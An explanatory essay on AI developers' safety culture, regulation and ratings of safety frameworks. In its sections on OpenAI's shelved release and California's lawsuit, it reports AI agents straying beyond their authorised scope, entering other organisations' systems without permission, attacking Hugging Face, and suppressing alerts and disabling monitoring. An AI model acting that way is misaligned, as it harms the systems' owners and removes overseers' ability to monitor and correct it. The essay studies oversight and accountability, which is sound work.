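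Robinson thought the remedy had to go deeper than particular rules or laws. "We need to talk about culture," he wrote, as quoted in People Matters. He wanted frontier developers to work more like nuclear power stations and airports, where people plan slowly and use overlapping safeguards so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports his two proposals. Companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and before building much more capable systems they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

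In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment. The company argues that AI will improve through a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing systems gradually also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI once withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, but came to see such caution as out of proportion to how powerful those systems were.

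Its argument holds as long as people notice each failure and can recover from it. Nuclear plant operators and airlines also learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Robinson answers in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown. Nobody could learn from such a failure in time for the next release.

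The nuclear comparison has limits. Engineers understand a reactor's physics well enough to list most of the ways it can fail and build a barrier against each, while an AI developer may have to test a model to find out what it can do. Robinson partly concedes this by calling for new science. But the comparison fits testing well. The Hugging Face attack, like Chernobyl, began during a test, so a developer needs nuclear-style planning for its experiments as well as its releases.

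Other former employees have described the same pace but judged it differently. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024 and complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Calvin French-Owen, who left in 2025, described building the coding agent Codex in seven weeks, from first code to launch. According to Inc. Russia, he admired how quickly teams could form and act, and thought the company took practical risks such as misuse and biological weapons seriously. People who write safety reports may feel pressured by the same speed that product builders find freeing.

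### OpenAI's reply and the shelved release

OpenAI told reporters that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Mint, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. For example, an agent with this problem might be told to repair one file and change the security settings of another. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and had notified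 more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence of a working safety culture than any policy. OpenAI's decision to do so shows that at least one set of internal tests could stop a launch. Robinson's essay, which appeared five days after the report, describes how the company behaves from one launch to the next, and this decision doesn't refute it. OpenAI made the decision after months of public incidents, when another failure would have been particularly embarrassing.

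Outsiders would need the test results for earlier models to judge whether OpenAI changed its standard. If GPT-6.1 Astra strayed no more often than its predecessors, OpenAI has tightened its standard, but if it strayed much more often, the company may have applied the old standard to a worse model. Outsiders would also want to know whether anyone proposed accepting the new rate because it was only slightly worse than the last one.

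### California's suit against OpenAI

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, rejected calls to slow AI development and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may already face for rogue agents, according to Tom's Hardware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began to test some of that liability on 16 November, when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. No court has ruled on his allegations.

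IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the 31-page complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint refers to "deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety" and testing a dangerous product without oversight, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

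According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press reported.

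In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. If earlier losses of control had come to seem routine, the case would resemble Vaughan's account of Challenger. To establish this, a court would need evidence of what staff knew before July, what they compared it with and who decided to continue.

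The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he acknowledged that frontier models can be legitimate tools for cyber defence, but said developers must ensure that these models don't carry out attacks, including during testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

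OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. His main objection is that every major laboratory has identified the same problem.

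That objection could support either side. If every developer loses control of agents, the cause may be a technical problem that no culture could have solved by July. But engineers find a deviation easiest to accept when all their competitors have it, and safety standards can slip across a whole industry.

The state wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct. The penalties alone might be small. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations by each of two defendants would total $400,000, although a court might count violations differently. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the pretrial exchange of evidence could give a fuller account of what happened. The public might never see that evidence if the parties settle.

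The suit also gives companies a reason to count fewer incidents, since its most striking figure comes from OpenAI's own count. In September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. US aviation has faced a similar problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system under which pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could similarly protect prompt reports of near misses while still punishing concealment and serious harm.

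### What leaders can change

Staff learn what a company values largely from what happens to their colleagues. Suppose one manager launches four products on time, but only because her team skips two tests. Another launches three on time and delays the fourth by three weeks after finding a fault. If the company promotes the first manager, its other managers will conclude that meeting deadlines matters more than testing, regardless of the safety policy. The promotion committee should therefore review each launch's test records as well as its dates. It should not reward delays automatically, because managers would then delay launches unnecessarily to improve their chances of promotion.

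Leaders also set the launch dates that put everyone else under pressure. If safety tests take ten days and one release in four needs another 15 days for repairs and retesting, a plan that allows only ten days assumes the tests will pass. The company can allow 25 days and use any spare time for the next project, or give customers a date only after the tests are complete. Either way, a competitor may launch first. Leaders should acknowledge this risk openly, because staff will otherwise assume the old date still counts.

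An organisation with thousands of near misses needs a way to choose which ones to investigate. Suppose a developer records 12,000 in three months. Software sorts them by how many safeguards were left to stop the agent from causing harm, and finds 30 cases with only one left. People who know the system investigate all 30, ask what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, and name someone to make each repair. They also check a random 100 of the other 11,970. If two of those were misclassified, then probably about 240 of the 11,970 were, and the developer needs a better way of sorting them.

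Reviewers should compare each incident with the original rule, since comparing it with last month's incidents would hide gradual drift. Extending a temporary exception should require as much evidence as granting it did.

When a company stops a launch or a training run, its leaders can tell staff who found the problem, what the evidence was and how much the stop cost. How they treat a false alarm may matter even more. If an engineer halts a training run for two days, at a cost of $3 million, and the alarm turns out to have come from a faulty sensor, a sensible executive will thank her and have the sensor repaired. If he asks her in front of the team why she wasted the money, the next engineer to see an alarm will probably wait for more evidence.

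## What the rules require and how AI developers score

A regulator can require a company to state who is responsible for each risk, who checks their work and how staff can object, but it can't make an executive thank an engineer who raised a false alarm. Rules for AI developers increasingly include such requirements, and researchers have begun to grade what the companies publish in response.

### The EU code of practice

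The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk, and the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which correspond closely to the governing body and the three lines of defence. Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, who pass parts of this responsibility to the managers below them.

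The rule that a large developer's monitoring executive must stay out of research and product development is stricter than the usual three lines model. Anthropic's chief science officer, who reportedly served as its Responsible Scaling Officer from 2024, could not fill the monitoring role alone if he also ran research. Signatories also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that has to ask the head of research for processors can't rerun a test he doesn't want repeated.

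A separate measure commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The drafters give seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
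- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- It does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

The items on surveys and reporting channels are unusual because a company can meet them only if its staff behave in a certain way. A chief executive can announce a commitment to safety, but he can't make employees say in an anonymous survey that they feel able to contradict him. All seven items are only examples, however, so a signatory could promote its risk culture in other ways without running a survey.

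The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. About two dozen companies signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Few outsiders can yet say how strictly the Commission will interpret a company's commitment on risk culture.

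### SB 53, ISO/IEC 42001 and Guideline E-23

California requires less but makes more of it public. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it. The law does not require a risk officer or an internal audit function, so a developer could comply by stating that its chief executive makes every decision and chooses whom to consult. But anyone can read that description, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework.

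Under SB 53, a company that promises an independent review of every release can be fined for skipping one. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to replace the specific commitments that would be most useful to outsiders with phrases such as "may consider", which promise almost nothing. The EU code partly guards against this because the Commission can compare a signatory's framework with the measures in the code. But signatories submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only part of them.

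ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in any organisation. To meet it, senior managers must set an AI policy and assign responsibilities, and the organisation must assess risks, give staff a way to report concerns and carry out internal audits at planned intervals. An outside body can then certify that it has done so. The certificate gives some assurance because an outsider has looked at the records, but the organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers and how much risk to accept. A developer could obtain one that covers its customer service chatbot but not its research on unreleased models.

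Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk management in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI, whereas the American guidance in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic systems. Canadian banks and insurers will have to keep an inventory of the models they build or buy, rate the risk of each, and have people independent of the developers review them in proportion to that risk. E-23 does not bind AI developers, but a bank that has to justify a supplier's model to OSFI will ask the supplier for test records, and the bank has far more bargaining power than the 25-person hiring company.

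### The study of twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the fullest attempt to grade developers' written commitments. It assessed the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates AI companies. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

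The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for limited information, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, 75 for substantial detail, and 90 or 100 for comprehensive or exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed governance and another assessed the rest, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published the reason for each score, so readers can see where they disagree.

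The median score was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent for risk governance. The table gives the main scores, in per cent, and shows three of the governance results separately. The culture column averages the scores for tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture.

| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 75 | 25 | 63 |
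| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 47 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 32 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 58 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Cohere (Canada) | 8 | 7 | 25 | 0 | 7 |

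None of the twelve developers described a central function that coordinates all its risk management. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only G42 had a clear management risk committee. Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50 per cent. Many had therefore explained how they make the decision without saying who would check it. OpenAI and Naver scored 90 per cent for a board committee that oversees risk, and OpenAI also scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

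To see what the industry could already do, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company with all of those practices would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. The median governance score was 20 per cent, and this gap was the largest among the four groups of criteria. The researchers suggest that companies could close much of it by borrowing practices from other industries, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and audit functions, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. This is persuasive, but some of the best scores came from companies that don't build the most capable models. G42 can promise annual external audits more easily than a company about to release a model that can break into computers. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

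### What the scores measure

NVIDIA earned the highest score for risk culture, 75 per cent. In its framework, the company writes about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, and describes interviews with engineering teams and regular safety drills. These practices are sensible, but the researchers did not observe a drill or ask engineers whether they had taken part in one. xAI scored 50 per cent, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less because they wrote little about risk culture in these documents, but the scores do not measure how their staff behave.

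The study looked only at the frameworks, so a company could get no credit for policies it had published elsewhere. OpenAI scored 25 per cent for speak-up culture because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Its separate Raising Concerns Policy has prohibited retaliation since 2024. Anthropic scored 25 per cent on internal audit, although it announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which requires internal audits. Those audits may be much narrower than the function Schuett recommends, but the score still understates Anthropic's internal auditing.

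Scores that are too high are more worrying than scores that are too low. A company that promises an independent risk team gets credit whether or not it hires anyone. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results that its framework had promised. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a company described a process but could not judge how good the process was, so a developer could score well for having a threshold even if it had set the threshold too high to matter.

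They defend the method by arguing that companies ought to document these things publicly, and that a framework that omits them is inadequate at face value. This is fair for a study of accountability, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made. But it is a poor reason to use the scores to rank risk culture, which they were not designed to do. Culture makes up only 10 per cent of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. If Meta had scored 100 per cent for risk culture instead of zero, its overall score would have risen by less than one point.

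### A rival index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gathered public documents, press reports, test results and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in areas they knew about, weighing the 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones. A reader can therefore trace the reasons for NVIDIA's 75 per cent in the SaferAI study more easily than those for Anthropic's B for governance in the index.

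Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second overall in both assessments, and no company does well in either. In the index, Anthropic's overall grade was C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The agreement between the assessments is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading.

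The two assessments differ on Google DeepMind and xAI. Of the five companies in both, Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score in the SaferAI study, at 12 per cent, but the third-best governance grade in the index, a C-. It lost marks in the study for vague wording, such as a reference to unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The index's governance grade depends mostly on company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, areas where Google DeepMind could get credit for documents outside its framework.

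xAI came second of the twelve for culture in the SaferAI study, with 58 per cent, helped by a promise to protect whistleblowers. In the index it failed on governance. One reviewer found no defined decision-making authority in its framework and no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI has signed the EU chapter that asks for all of these. The two results are compatible if xAI wrote a good paragraph about speaking up and little about who would act on what people said.

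The Future of Life Institute also considers how companies have treated staff who objected, which comes closer to assessing behaviour. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found similar mismatches between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. This evidence is also biased, because it depends on disputes becoming public. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reported retaliation at companies such as DeepSeek, where staff might be content or too frightened to talk to a journalist.

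Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views. Companies get credit for answering its survey, which five of the nine did, and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could reject that statement and still run careful tests. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it can't verify what companies tell it.

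### Frameworks revised since the study

Some of the SaferAI scores are already out of date because they cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 and has since revised again. The February version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's governance grade rose from a B- in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, to a B in the next index. One reviewer nevertheless wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because a company may improve how it makes decisions while promising less about what it will decide.

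Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was still scoring them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but the revised version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it might give outside testers unredacted documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company gave a clear reason for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks.

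Meta has published a more detailed framework, and its grade for frameworks in the index rose from D+ to C- between December and July. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Reviewers for the index want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That would make the group a decision-maker and give it the same conflict of interest that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already has. A better change would be to require the chief executive to send the board a written reason each time he overrules the group.

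### Measures closer to behaviour

A company could start assessing its risk culture with the anonymous survey that the EU drafters suggest. It could ask staff whether they had a safety concern in the past six months, whether they raised it, and what happened next. These questions reveal more than asking whether staff "feel comfortable" raising concerns, since many will say yes because they have never had a concern. An outside firm should hold the answers and not report results for groups so small that a manager could guess who wrote what.

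A survey result can be far from the true figure when many staff don't reply. Suppose 240 of 400 staff answer and 192 of them, or 80 per cent, say they would report a problem with a launch. The true figure for all staff could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of the other 160 would report a problem, to 88 per cent, if all of them would. The company should publish the response rate with the result. It should also compare teams, since the team that runs the dangerous-capability tests could be at 30 per cent even if the average is 80 per cent.

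The time a company takes to resolve concerns is harder to embellish, provided the company counts the unresolved ones. Suppose staff raise 20 concerns in the spring. By the end of the summer, the company has closed 12 in an average of nine days, and the other 8 have been open for more than 60 days. Reporting that "concerns take nine days to resolve" would be misleading because it leaves out the open cases. The share of all concerns resolved within 60 days, here 60 per cent, is a better figure. Managers can also close a case without doing anything about it, so someone outside their chain of command should reread a sample of closed cases and ask the people who raised them whether the answer dealt with the problem.

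The number of launches changed after review is more useful when reported with the number in which reviewers missed faults. Suppose a developer reviews 24 launches in a year and changes 6 because of what reviewers found. Another 5 need urgent repairs within a month for faults that were present at the review. If all 6 changes dealt with real faults, reviewers caught faults in 6 of the 11 launches known to have had them, or 55 per cent. The calculation leaves out faults that take years to appear, which may include the worst ones.

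Managers will try to improve any figure that affects their bonus, and a company that publishes its own survey has an interest in the result. An embedded assessor could run the survey, draw the sample of closed cases and compare the launch proposals with what the company released. The agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 do not include this work, though it would require little access to model designs, the secrets developers most want to protect.
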